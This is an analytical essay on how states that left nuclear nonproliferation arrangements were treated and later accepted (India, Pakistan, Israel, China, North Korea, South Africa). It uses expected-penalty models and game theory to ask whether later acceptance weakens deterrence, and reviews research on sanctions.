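South Africa's nuclear programme began with American reactor technology, and the country secretly built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, according to NTI, and South Africa joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in July 1991. De Klerk first told parliament about the weapons in March 1993. IAEA inspectors confirmed later that year that the programme was gone.

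Other governments then admitted South Africa to two groups that control nuclear trade, the Zangger Committee in 1993 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1995 (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). India, which kept its weapons, is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The change in South Africa's conduct explains its acceptance better than its strategic value does. South Africa had been useful to Washington as an opponent of communism, but it became less useful when the Cold War ended. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, de Klerk writes that the Soviet collapse removed one of his country's main security concerns, so keeping the weapons "no longer made any sense". Democracy may also have helped, but South Africa had joined the NPT and the Zangger Committee before its first election open to all races, in 1994.

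### What six cases can show

In the table, "partly" means an explanation accounts for some of a country's treatment but does not account for another important part, or for when the treatment changed.

| Country | Type of promise | Timing | Strategic value | Later conduct | Form of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| India | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |
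| North Korea | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Pakistan | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Israel | Fails | Fails | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| South Africa | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits | Partly |

The type of promise does not explain why the United States sanctioned Pakistan but spared Israel, since neither had signed the NPT. Timing does not explain Israel's treatment, because it was a latecomer and still escaped serious penalties. Form of government does not explain the treatment of China or of Pakistan, which got its sanctions relief under a military ruler. Later conduct does not explain China's treatment, and it is unclear whether it explains Israel's, because Nixon accepted Israel's programme before the country had much of a record to judge.

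Strategic value does not explain how South Africa was treated, so none of the five explanations fits every case. It still seems the best single explanation for countries that kept their weapons, because their treatment changed at about the same time as their strategic value. Both changed for China in 1971, India in 2005 and Pakistan in 1981, 1990 and 2001, while the other four factors mostly stayed the same.

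Six cases are enough to refute the claim that one factor always decides, but not to measure how much each factor matters. "Value" is also a loose concept, since it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a favoured country was useful. And the cases are not independent, because Bush lifted the sanctions on India and Pakistan in the same memorandum.

All six countries also succeeded in building a weapon, so looking only at them exaggerates how much a country's value to Washington protected it. Rabinowitz and Miller note that the United States went to great lengths to stop Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany from getting the bomb, even though all three were valued partners. Being useful to Washington apparently protected countries that already had nuclear weapons more than those still trying to get them.

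There may be explanations other than these five. Israel's case suggests that it matters whether a country tests openly. One reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable asks whether there was a North-South divide, because the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American officials in ways that the British and French tests did not.

### What a state planning its own exit would infer

The explanations imply different strategies for a government thinking of leaving a shared arrangement with what it has gained. If a country's treatment depends on the type of promise it made, the government should keep its commitments vague from the start, or use a legal right to withdraw before it violates anything. If treatment depends on timing, it should act before the others agree on a cut-off date.

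If a country's treatment depends on its later conduct, a government can leave the lab, keep the technology to itself and wait for better treatment. India's experience suggests that the wait could be long, but this is the only explanation that would give a state a reason to behave well after leaving. If treatment depends on the form of government, a democracy can expect leniency, while a dictatorship can do little to improve its prospects without changing its political system.

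If strategic value decides how a state is treated, a large state can expect acceptance because it has a market that others want to enter and an army that they may want on their side, and it will still have both after their anger has faded. A small state can expect acceptance only if a crisis makes it useful, as the war in Afghanistan did for Pakistan, and it may lose favour again when the crisis ends.

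Some governments have already drawn this conclusion. A critic writing for Pacific Forum in 2006 expected Iran to learn from the India deal that the United States breaks its rules for countries it considers "important enough". According to Perkovich, some Iranians said privately that they hoped for acceptance because Iran was important, as India was. He also reports that in July 2008 a North Korean diplomat insisted that his country should get a working nuclear power plant before it finished disarming. When an American objected that North Korea was not India, the diplomat replied that this was beside the point: "You decided India was your friend, so you did what it wanted."

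## The argument that later acceptance weakens deterrence

The North Korean diplomat who cited India's treatment in July 2008 had drawn the lesson that critics of the India deal feared. In *The US's Nuclear Cave-In*, Cirincione (2006) warned that the deal would hurt efforts to stop later states from building weapons. In *Assessing the India Deal*, Ashton Carter (2006), a Harvard professor who later became US secretary of defense, told the Senate that earlier administrations had refused to accept India's arsenal partly because other states might conclude that they could "end run" the NPT if they waited thirty years.

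The fear concerns deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by making its expected penalty greater than its expected gain. In what follows, a "leaver" is any state that takes what it gained from a shared arrangement and builds weapons with it, whether or not it formally withdraws from a treaty. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A government that is thinking of leaving weighs the gain against the penalty it expects.
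2. It bases that expectation partly on how earlier cases ended.
3. When other governments accept an earlier leaver, they cut its penalty short, so later leavers expect a shorter penalty too.
4. Acceptance therefore makes leaving more attractive.

### Whether governments weigh the penalty

Some governments want nuclear weapons so badly that no realistic sanction would stop them. Carter thought North Korea paid almost no attention to whether the NPT's rules were consistent, and he described its tolerance for isolation as "legendary". He thought fear of attack and national pride were deeper causes of Iran's nuclear programme. If he was right, forgiving India made little difference to either country.

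But the argument only requires that penalties can sway some governments that are close to undecided. Carter called these states "in-betweens" and listed South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and three former Soviet republics. They turned away from nuclear weapons for many reasons, but in his account the prospect of lasting isolation influenced each state.

Carter's list is probably too long. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their bombs to escape sanctions, because the sanctions over apartheid would have continued anyway. In his view, they dismantled the bombs to keep them from a Black-majority government. Still, at least one of the other states on the list probably considered the penalty.

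### What governments learn from earlier cases

Governments seldom reveal how precedents affect their decisions, and when they cite one in public, they may only be looking for an excuse. Hassan Rouhani, then in charge of Iran's nuclear negotiations, made one of the few candid statements on the subject in a speech to a government council in Tehran in November 2004. An Iranian journal published the speech the following year.

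In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Rouhani (2005) argues that Iran needed time to complete its fuel cycle, the set of plants that produce and process reactor fuel. He told the council that other countries had not wanted Pakistan to have a bomb or Brazil to have a fuel cycle, but both had succeeded and "the world started to work with them". He expected Iran's situation to change in the same way once the world had no choice. In the same passage, he denied that Iran had ever wanted a bomb.

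Rouhani's remarks are good evidence that governments learn from how earlier cases ended. But he spoke eight months before Bush and Singh announced their deal, so he cannot have learned this from India's exemption. He had already learned it from how Pakistan was treated. If the United States had refused India, other governments could still have pointed to Pakistan, so the waiver may have raised their expectations of acceptance less than its critics supposed.

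A government could also draw the opposite lesson from India if it considers the decades of punishment as well as the later acceptance. Carter expected many governments to see thirty years in the "penalty box", with heavy losses of prestige and technology, as enough of a warning. Tellis wrote in a 2015 article for the Carnegie Endowment that until 2005 India had been "the example to be made of" for any state that wanted nuclear weapons. Whether such a long punishment deters other governments depends on how much the prospect of a late pardon reduces the penalty they expect.

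### How much a chance of acceptance takes off the penalty

Suppose a leaver pays a penalty *c* in the first year. In every later year there is a chance *h* that other governments lift the penalty for good. The leaver also cares less about the distant future, so it multiplies the penalty by a discount factor *d* for each year it has to wait. The second year's penalty is then worth *d*(1 − *h*)*c* today, the third year's is worth *d*²(1 − *h*)²*c*, and so on. These terms add up to:

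expected penalty = *c* / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

The table gives the result for a yearly penalty of 10. A patient government has a discount factor of 0.95, and a short-sighted one has a discount factor of 0.8.

| Yearly chance of lifting | Average length of penalty | Expected penalty, patient government | Expected penalty, short-sighted government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Endless | 200 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 168 | 48 |
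| 0.03 | 33 years | 127 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 69 | 36 |

If the yearly chance of relief is 3 percent, the average wait is 33 years, close to the 34 that India waited between its first test and its waiver. For a patient government, even this chance of relief removes more than a third of the penalty, mainly because relief may come early. A government that leaves has about a one-in-four chance of relief within ten years.

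The result is different if governments treat India's 34 years as a fixed term. A penalty that lasts exactly 34 years is worth about 165 to a patient government, because the years after that count for little today. Carter's view that India's penalty had lasted long enough to warn others is therefore more convincing if every government expects the same term. Pakistan's experience suggests that they should not, since the United States imposed and lifted sanctions on it as American needs changed.

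Late acceptance hardly matters to a short-sighted government. Its expected penalty falls only from 50 to about 45, and a fixed term of 34 years would leave it at almost exactly 50. It cares much more about how soon the penalty begins. A delay of three years, like the one between North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT and the first UN sanctions, would cut its expected penalty by almost half. Governments that worry about short-sighted leaders should put more effort into responding quickly than into refusing forgiveness decades later.

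These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can measure a government's patience or the yearly chance it assumes. But they show that the same pardon can matter a great deal to one government and hardly at all to another.

### Which states the change would tempt

A government leaves if its gain is larger than the penalty it expects. For a patient government, the penalty is 200 if it never ends and 127 if it ends with acceptance. A government that would gain 100 stays in both cases, and one that would gain 250 leaves in both. Acceptance changes the decision only for a government whose gain is between 127 and 200. Carter's "in-betweens" are the states in this range, and he suggested Brazil as a future example. There may be several such states at any given time, or none.

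The nonproliferation regime has survived the India agreement, as Tellis (2023) observes, and the more alarming predictions of 2006 look exaggerated. But survival is a low standard, because some members could become more willing to leave without anyone noticing until one of them left.

Carter was more worried about the governments that enforce the rules than about those that might break them. The United States had long pressed other suppliers to resist their own nuclear industries, and after it changed its policy on India, those suppliers might feel free to choose where to apply the rules. He expected this of China with Pakistan, Russia with Iran, and some European companies everywhere. Such selective enforcement would reduce the yearly penalty, *c* in the formula. Halving *c* halves the expected penalty for every government, however patient, so weaker enforcement could weaken deterrence more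 than the hope of a pardon. China later sold reactors to Pakistan over other suppliers' objections, though it might have done so without the Indian precedent.

### Charging for acceptance

Governments can demand something in return for acceptance. Suppose they lift a penalty only if the leaver gives up something it values as much as escaping the rest of the penalty. In the example, a patient government values escaping an endless penalty of 10 a year at 200, whenever the penalty is lifted, so it would have to give up something it values at 200.

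The leaver then expects penalties worth 127 and concessions worth, on average and in today's terms, another 73. The total is 200, the same as if the penalties were never lifted. If the yearly chance of lifting is 10 percent, the two parts are 69 and 131, which again total 200. Demanding concessions worth as much as the penalties being lifted therefore leaves deterrence unchanged, however soon acceptance comes. If governments demand only half as much, the total in the first case falls to about 164.

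To be accepted later, the leaver has to give up something it values. A promise to continue existing policy doesn't meet that test, and several of India's commitments were promises of this kind. Carter (2005), in *The India Deal*, pointed out that the United States gave India recognition at once in return for vaguer benefits later. He also asked why the United States should make concessions for a partnership that was in India's interest as well. By this standard, India gave up far less than the penalty would have taken from it.

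It is also hard for governments to get full concessions from a leaver in return for forgiving it. If the leaver thinks there is a 3 percent chance each year that others will forgive it for nothing, avoiding the rest of its penalty is worth only 127 to it, so it will refuse to make concessions worth 200. Governments can get the full 200 only if they can convince the leaver that no one will forgive it for nothing.

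### Why governments stop punishing

The threat is hard to make convincing because the leaver can see that the punishers' interests will change. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A penalty worth threatening beforehand may not be worth keeping up afterwards. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the idea with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and it could discourage people by refusing to build dams and levees. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build and the government then pays for the levees.

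The same reasoning applies to leavers, and a simplified version of the paper's mathematics makes it more exact. Let *p* be the penalty, *x* the likelihood that a state leaves, and *S* the welfare of the other governments. Once a state has left, *x* is in the past, so the others choose the penalty at which ∂*S*/∂*p* = 0. Before anyone leaves, however, the best penalty satisfies:

∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*p*) = 0

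The second term, the value of deterrence, is positive because leaving is harmful and a harsher expected penalty makes it less likely. Governments would therefore like to promise a harsher penalty than they will later want to impose.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. A government that thinks carefully about the whole future can still go wrong when it lifts a penalty, because nothing makes it consider how others' expectations of that decision influenced their earlier choices.

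Carter's advice to Congress is a good example. He thought that the nuclear part of the India deal, taken alone, was bad for the United States, and that refusing recognition had served a purpose. But by 2006 nobody could realistically hope to eliminate India's arsenal, Bush had already offered recognition, and a retreat would have damaged the new partnership, so he advised Congress not to renegotiate. The advice was sensible at the time, but a government that expects such advice has less to fear from building a bomb.

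The usual remedy is to bind policymakers with rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules make official announcements credible. If people believe there will be no flood relief, they do not build where it floods, and nobody needs relief. The US Congress tried something similar with nuclear penalties. The political scientist Nicholas Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Congress began passing laws in the 1970s that made penalties mandatory, and that this made American threats more credible. But Congress can also change these laws, as it did for India in 1998 and again in 2006.

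A rule can deter even if the punishment eventually ends. Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone use it, but if inventors expected this, they would invent less. The solution is a patent that lasts a limited number of years. A penalty with a long fixed term would be a similar compromise. In the example above, a term of 34 years kept more than four-fifths of the deterrent effect on a patient government.

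### Penalties that survive renegotiation

Sanctions usually involve many governments. Each bears the cost of its own sanctions, but the warning to future leavers benefits all of them. Suppose 45 suppliers each lose 1 unit a year by refusing to sell, and each refusal gives every one of the 45 governments added safety worth 0.1 units. Each refusal is then worth 4.5 units to the group, but the supplier that refuses loses 1 and gains only 0.1, so it would rather sell and leave the punishing to others. France's fuel sales to India after American shipments ended fit this pattern.

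Sanctions on Iran came under the same strain. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they damaged the economies of Iran's trading partners, including many EU states, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China, and this threatened to break up the sanctions coalition before the 2015 nuclear agreement.

Punishers may also agree with the offender to end the punishment. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies two players who play the same game repeatedly. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. In the standard theory, the threat of endless mutual cheating keeps both players cooperating. But if one of them cheats, carrying out the threat gives both 0 in every round, so both would prefer to resume cooperating and get 2 each. A player who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

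Farrell and Maskin therefore look for agreements in which the two players never both prefer to skip the punishment. Under such an agreement in this game, the offender makes amends by cooperating for some rounds while the victim cheats, so the victim gets 3 and the offender gets −1. Both then return to cooperation. The victim earns more during the punishment than it would by forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive early. The offender accepts because refusing would restart the punishment. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) identifies an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions.

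Making the leaver give something up in return for acceptance works in much the same way, because the punishers gain from it. A trade ban is more like mutual cheating, since both sides lose sales for as long as it lasts.

With more countries the problem becomes worse. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applies the idea to treaties among *N* countries. Each country that cooperates pays a cost *k* and receives a benefit *g* for every country that cooperates, including itself. A country that defects pays nothing and receives *f* for every country that cooperates. If one country defects, it has to make amends by cooperating alone for a round while the others defect. The others are willing to carry out this punishment only if:

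*N* ≤ (*f* + *k*) / *g*

When *f* and *g* are both 3 and *k* is 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. If five tried, each punisher would get 3 during the punishment but 11 if they all overlooked the offence, so they would overlook it. When *f* and *g* are both 1 and *k* is 149, up to 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 from it. Barrett concludes that large groups can enforce full cooperation only where there is little to gain.

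Barrett's reasoning about punishers applies to nuclear sanctions, but his limits do not, because he had shared goods such as the ozone layer in mind and did not think the model suited trade agreements. Punishers are more tempted to forgive an offender when normal relations with it are more valuable, which helps to explain why a country with a large market, such as India, is harder to punish than one with a small market.

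Penalties therefore last longest when the countries imposing them lose little by keeping them. The suppliers wanted nuclear trade with India and restored it, but they lose almost nothing by keeping India out of their group. Voting rules also matter, because a single veto can keep a formal penalty in place, though it cannot make anyone enforce it.

### The case for penalties that can end

The opposing argument is that the prospect of acceptance gives a state a reason to behave well after it has left. If its penalty can never end, it might as well test again, enlarge its arsenal or sell its technology, like the outlaw in Pauly's book who reasons that "they can only hang me once".

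The formula can be used to calculate the size of that incentive. Suppose that a leaver has a 3 percent chance of relief each year if it behaves well and none if it does not. For a patient government, good behaviour then reduces the expected penalty from 200 to 127, a benefit of 73. The prospect of relief also weakens deterrence by 73. If governments can vary only the length of the penalty, every reward for restraint after leaving reduces the deterrent to leaving by the same amount.

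One way to soften this trade-off is for governments to hold harsher penalties in reserve, so that the penalty is 200 for only leaving the lab and higher for leaving and then selling the technology. This requires them to have penalties left to add, and after 2017 the Security Council had little left to threaten North Korea with except stricter enforcement.

The other governments could also require restraint in return for acceptance, such as an end to producing fissile material for weapons. The leaver would give up something it values, and the other governments would become safer. The restraint would have to be slightly less burdensome to the leaver than the full penalty, because otherwise the leaver would gain nothing by agreeing. Deterrence would then weaken only a little.

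Where a trade-off remains, the right balance depends on how much damage a leaver can do. Preventing another seller of nuclear technology like A. Q. Khan could be worth some loss of deterrence. It is less clear whether the hope of acceptance keeps countries from selling, since India kept its technology to itself for decades before anyone offered it a waiver.

The other half of the opposing argument concerns states that have not left or might still turn back. A threat influences a government only if the government can avoid the punishment by complying. The strategist Thomas Schelling, quoted by Knopf, wrote in 1960 that a threat of destruction needs "a corresponding implicit promise of non-destruction". Miller similarly argues that sanctions deter when the threat is credible, the penalty outweighs the benefit of the weapons, and the government believes it will escape the penalty if it refrains.

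Miller thinks the United States has neglected the last condition. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. In 2018 the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. Miller also counts North Korea, because the United States delayed benefits it had promised under the Agreed Framework, but North Korea's secret enrichment programme makes that case less clear.

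Pauly reaches a similar conclusion from government records. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time. These figures leave out governments that never needed an explicit threat, so they understate how well deterrence works, but they suggest that power alone is not enough to make threats succeed. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He saw no way to end the sanctions, so he had little reason to keep cooperating.

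Rouhani's speech describes the same difficulty as Iranian officials saw it. In September 2003 the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's past nuclear work. Iranian officials feared being sent to the Security Council either way, for what a complete account would reveal or for disobedience if the account was incomplete. Britain, France and Germany then promised to resist a referral if Iran disclosed everything. Iran handed over what Rouhani called a complete picture, and that November the three governments blocked the American proposal for a referral. Rouhani also said that Iran had already decided to take these steps with or without a European promise, so the promise may not have been what persuaded Iran to disclose.

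The evidence for assurance is fairly strong, but most of it concerns states that gave up weapons work or agreed to limit it. Such states need to know that compliance will bring relief, but they do not need to see other governments accept a country that keeps its bombs. South Africa's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group after it destroyed its weapons gave that assurance without rewarding a leaver, which India's waiver did not do. The need for assurance is therefore a good reason to forgive states that turn back, but a weaker reason to accept those that do not.

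It is stronger when a state will clearly never disarm but might accept limits. Relief for a freeze, as South Korea proposed in July 2026, may then be the only deal available.

Pauly also warns that measures that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible. If a law forces a president to impose sanctions, a would-be leaver has reason to believe the penalty is real, but a state that has complied has reason to fear that the president may be unable to lift them. In the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, Iran secured the separation of the nuclear sanctions from those over other disputes, and the Obama administration worked out legislation that limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. The next president withdrew from the agreement three years later.

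## What the record shows about deterrence

Researchers can test whether the threat of American sanctions deters nuclear weapons programmes by comparing how governments behaved before and after about 1976. Before then, a government that started a weapons programme had little reason to expect American penalties. It had much more reason afterwards, because American laws passed in the 1970s made nuclear sanctions harder to avoid.

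### Miller's study of sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, made this comparison for a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a new data set of the sanctions that the United States imposed over nuclear weapons. He expected the threat of sanctions to work best on countries that depended heavily on the United States, because they had the most to lose. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, he measures dependence by trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. Andrew Coe, a political scientist, describes this measure in his review of the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

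Miller found that after 1976 the more dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The pattern held after he controlled for NPT ratification, which separately reduced the odds. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written soon after he finished his doctorate. New programmes fell from roughly one every two years to about one every 17. Sanctions may not have caused the whole decline, but Miller (2014) attributes most of it to them in *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, the thesis behind the article.

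This seems to conflict with the poor record of sanctions the United States actually imposed. Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Miller attributes the contrast to a selection effect. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters those 15, only the five that can manage without American trade and protection go ahead. Sanctions then fail against all five, so their success rate is zero, even though the threat prevented three-quarters of the programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, compares judging sanctions this way to judging traffic laws by counting speeding tickets and ignoring the drivers who kept to the limit.

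Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the government had misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they had not expected to be penalized, and both backed down. Iraq and Iran faced much broader international sanctions than they probably expected, and Iran backed down at least for a time.

Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, was more pessimistic about coercion, based on data on states that sought weapons between 1945 and 2012. Some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of backfiring, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. The two findings are compatible, because the threat of penalties has already failed to deter a state that is seeking weapons. Penalties probably have most of their effect before a programme begins.

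### What the reviewers questioned

The reviewers mostly accepted that sanctions deter, but some doubted that Miller could separate their effect from that of the NPT and the suppliers' first export rules, which also took effect in the 1970s. Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have influenced even countries that had not joined it, an effect that would not show up in Miller's data on ratification.

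Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. This shows that the treaty alone was not enough to prevent new programmes at first, though it may have become more effective as more countries joined. His reply about export controls is stronger, because the controls applied to everyone and so cannot easily explain why countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped launching programmes while some others continued to.

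The historian Jayita Sarkar objects that American policy was never as uniform as the laws suggest. Washington kept sending fuel to India after the 1978 law, overlooked Pakistan's programme during the war in Afghanistan, and said nothing in public about a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but argues that it was still much stricter than before 1964, when the United States considered helping France to get the bomb.

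In one of Sarkar's examples, deterrence seems to have survived an exception. The United States openly resumed aid to Pakistan in 1981, yet no country firmly aligned with Washington started a nuclear weapons programme in the decades that followed. But this was a milder test than India's waiver, because Pakistan had not yet exploded a bomb, and it lost the aid again in 1990.

It is harder to answer another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, who objected that Miller inferred what governments thought of American threats largely from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the threats and carried on anyway, because it feared the United States would abandon it regardless or hoped to keep the work secret. Miller agreed that more records from inside the governments concerned would have improved the book.

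Coe doubts that one country's bomb drives many others to build their own. Six countries had followed the United States in getting nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Washington was still able to stop most of the rest. If a new nuclear state prompts few others to build weapons, later accepting that state's weapons may prompt even fewer. Coe thinks the two superpowers opposed all new nuclear states because an exception for one side's friends would have led to exceptions for the other's. On this reasoning, the main danger of the India waiver was that another power would claim a similar exception for its own partner.

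### The forecasts about the India deal

Miller's sample ends in 2000, eight years before the waiver. His study is good evidence that a credible threat deters dependent countries, but it cannot show whether accepting India made the threat less credible. The only evidence on that is what happened after the waiver, which can at least be compared with what the deal's critics predicted.

Four days after the suppliers adopted the waiver, Squassoni (2008) argued in *Missed Opportunity* that it was "a serious blow" to the nonproliferation regime. She expected India to exploit differences between the suppliers' national positions. She also thought it might now be harder to persuade India to sign the test-ban treaty and stop making fissile material for weapons. Perkovich made broader predictions the following year in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*.

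| What critics feared | What followed |
|---|---|
| India would be less willing to sign the test-ban treaty or stop making fissile material for weapons | India has done neither, but it had refused both before the deal |
| India could resume nuclear tests at less cost to itself | India has not tested since 1998 |
| Pakistan would hold out against a ban on making fissile material for weapons | Pakistan has blocked negotiations on such a ban since 2009 |
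| Other countries would help Pakistan to even the score | China has built four more power reactors there |
| Major powers would go easier on the next violator | China and Russia voted for sanctions on Iran in 2010 and on North Korea until 2017 |

The forecasts about Pakistan were the most accurate. Perkovich expected Pakistan to see the deal as an added threat, because imported fuel would let India use more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan has used this argument in refusing to negotiate a ban. But it also objected to India's existing stocks of material, and it had planned a third plutonium reactor at its Khushab site before the deal, so it might have refused anyway.

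When the suppliers exempted India, China had supplied or was building two power reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan. It then built two more there and two larger ones near Karachi. The suppliers' rule on full-scope safeguards would normally forbid such sales, but China argued that they were covered by its cooperation with Pakistan, which began before it joined the group in 2004. This argument did not rely on India's exemption, and China might well have made it anyway. But the United States was in a weak position to object after winning an exemption for its own partner, much as one would expect from Coe's reasoning.

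After Bush turned down Pakistan's request for a nuclear deal, Pakistan kept asking for the same treatment as India. In May 2016 it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, about a week after India did. It has received neither a waiver nor membership. Perkovich had suggested that the group set criteria under which Pakistan could qualify for trade, using only conditions that India would also have met. That would have given Pakistan something to gain from restraint and made the next exemption less of a political favour.

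The forecast about enforcement was the least accurate. Perkovich feared that governments would excuse one violator after another by pointing to India, but China and Russia supported increasingly severe sanctions for almost a decade after the waiver. When they stopped enforcing the measures against North Korea, they had more immediate reasons, such as Russia's need for weapons in Ukraine.

### Why survival settles little

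Tellis is right that the nonproliferation regime survived the deal, though this is a limited claim. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) knew of no country without nuclear weapons that was actively developing them. No new country had acquired them in more than 15 years, compared with an average of one every seven years since the start of the nuclear age.

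But new programmes had become so rare before the waiver that their absence afterwards does not rule out a serious increase in the risk. Suppose new programmes start at random, on average once every 17 years. We would then expect about one in the 16 years between the waiver and Miller's paper, with a roughly 40 percent chance of none. If the waiver had doubled the rate, there would still be a roughly 15 percent chance of none.

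Other factors also limited the number of countries that built nuclear weapons. American alliances reduced many countries' need for a bomb, domestic politics made others reluctant, and some governments feared a military attack. Few governments found the decision so close that expecting a somewhat shorter penalty would have changed it.

Any harm might also take years to appear, since even China, with Soviet help, needed almost ten years to build a bomb. A government encouraged by how India was treated in 2008 might so far have built only civilian plants, which would help it build a bomb faster later.

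Tellis also gives a reason to think India was less fully accepted than the waiver suggests. He complains that, because of India's nuclear weapons, American export controls still deny it a wide range of technology, including advanced computing, X-ray equipment and parts for commercial space launches. He wants Washington to relax these controls, so he has an interest in stressing the burden. Even so, India was apparently still under some of the penalties 49 years after its first test, which should make its example less attractive to others.

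### Whether the threat itself is weakening

Deterrence could also decline for reasons unrelated to India. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American nonproliferation policy depended on material power, agreement between the two main parties, and legitimacy abroad, and finds all three in decline. On one index of the resources a state needs to win a conventional war, the American share of the world total fell from 15 to 13 percent between 1989 and 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 23 percent.

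The change is even clearer in the nuclear industry. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction has begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, and Russia and China together supplied 19. Customers can therefore refuse American conditions. In 2014 the United States wanted a binding agreement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions.

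If Miller is right that dependence makes the threat effective, a decline in dependence weakens the threat even if nobody pardons another leaver. A government that can trade with China has less need for forgiveness from Washington. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017 without them. Such trade lowers the yearly penalty in the expected-penalty formula.

Anderson and colleagues expect the United States to have less influence over other countries' decisions and to have to offer more for the agreements it gets, but they do not predict a wave of new programmes. They think financial sanctions may stay effective longer than other tools, because so many payments pass through networks that the United States dominates. But using these sanctions often gives other countries a reason to build their own networks. Miller shares the concern about sanctions but is more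 optimistic about American allies, since the United States has repeatedly used both pressure and reassurance to keep them from building weapons.

### Iran, South Korea and Saudi Arabia

Iran is an obvious place to look for an effect of the waiver, because some Iranians privately hoped the world would accept their programme as it had accepted India's. Yet in 2015, seven years after the waiver, Iran agreed to strict limits in return for sanctions relief. Its leaders would have had little reason to concede so much if they had been confident that the world would accept their programme without limits. They kept an enrichment programme, though, partly because the other governments in the talks did not want to demand that it end permanently.

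The American withdrawal from that agreement in 2018 probably did more harm than the waiver. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, 72 percent of Iranians agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile. By 2024 Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within days, although American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one. Miller thought Iran's leaders might try to build one, believing that the United States and Israel lacked the will or means to go to war over it.

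That concern about American will is now out of date. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 2026 CNAS was reporting on diplomacy around a US-Iran war. A country in Iran's position now has to fear an attack before it has a weapon, and later acceptance would not undo the damage. Some governments may also notice that Iran was bombed when it had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has dozens, was offered talks. They could conclude that the danger lies in the years before the first test and that they should get through those years as quickly and secretly as possible.

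South Korea is a better test of economic threats because it depends heavily on the United States for both trade and protection. Miller's theory predicts that South Korea will not pursue nuclear weapons, even though three-quarters of its people want them.

*Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) concludes that a US ally that left the NPT and its safeguards would lose arms sales from the US government, even if it never began a weapons programme. The president could not waive this penalty. Highsmith worked on the 1998 sanctions against India and Pakistan as a State Department lawyer. A nuclear test would add the penalties those countries faced, including bans on American bank loans to the ally's government and on exports of many dual-use goods. Only a new law could lift these added penalties.

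Congress did pass laws to relieve the sanctions on India and Pakistan, but both economies lost foreign investment and suffered other damage that lasted long after the sanctions ended. Governments cannot order investors to return or restore the lost years of growth by lifting their sanctions. Highsmith concludes that an ally might get relief but could never be sure of it, because Congress could refuse it, delay it or lift only some of the penalties.

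The United States has so far kept South Korea from building nuclear weapons partly by offering it stronger security assurances. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of its forces, and South Korea reaffirmed its nonproliferation commitments. Public debate about building a bomb has continued, but in the summer of 2026 the South Korean government was proposing a freeze of North Korea's programme rather than seeking its own weapons.

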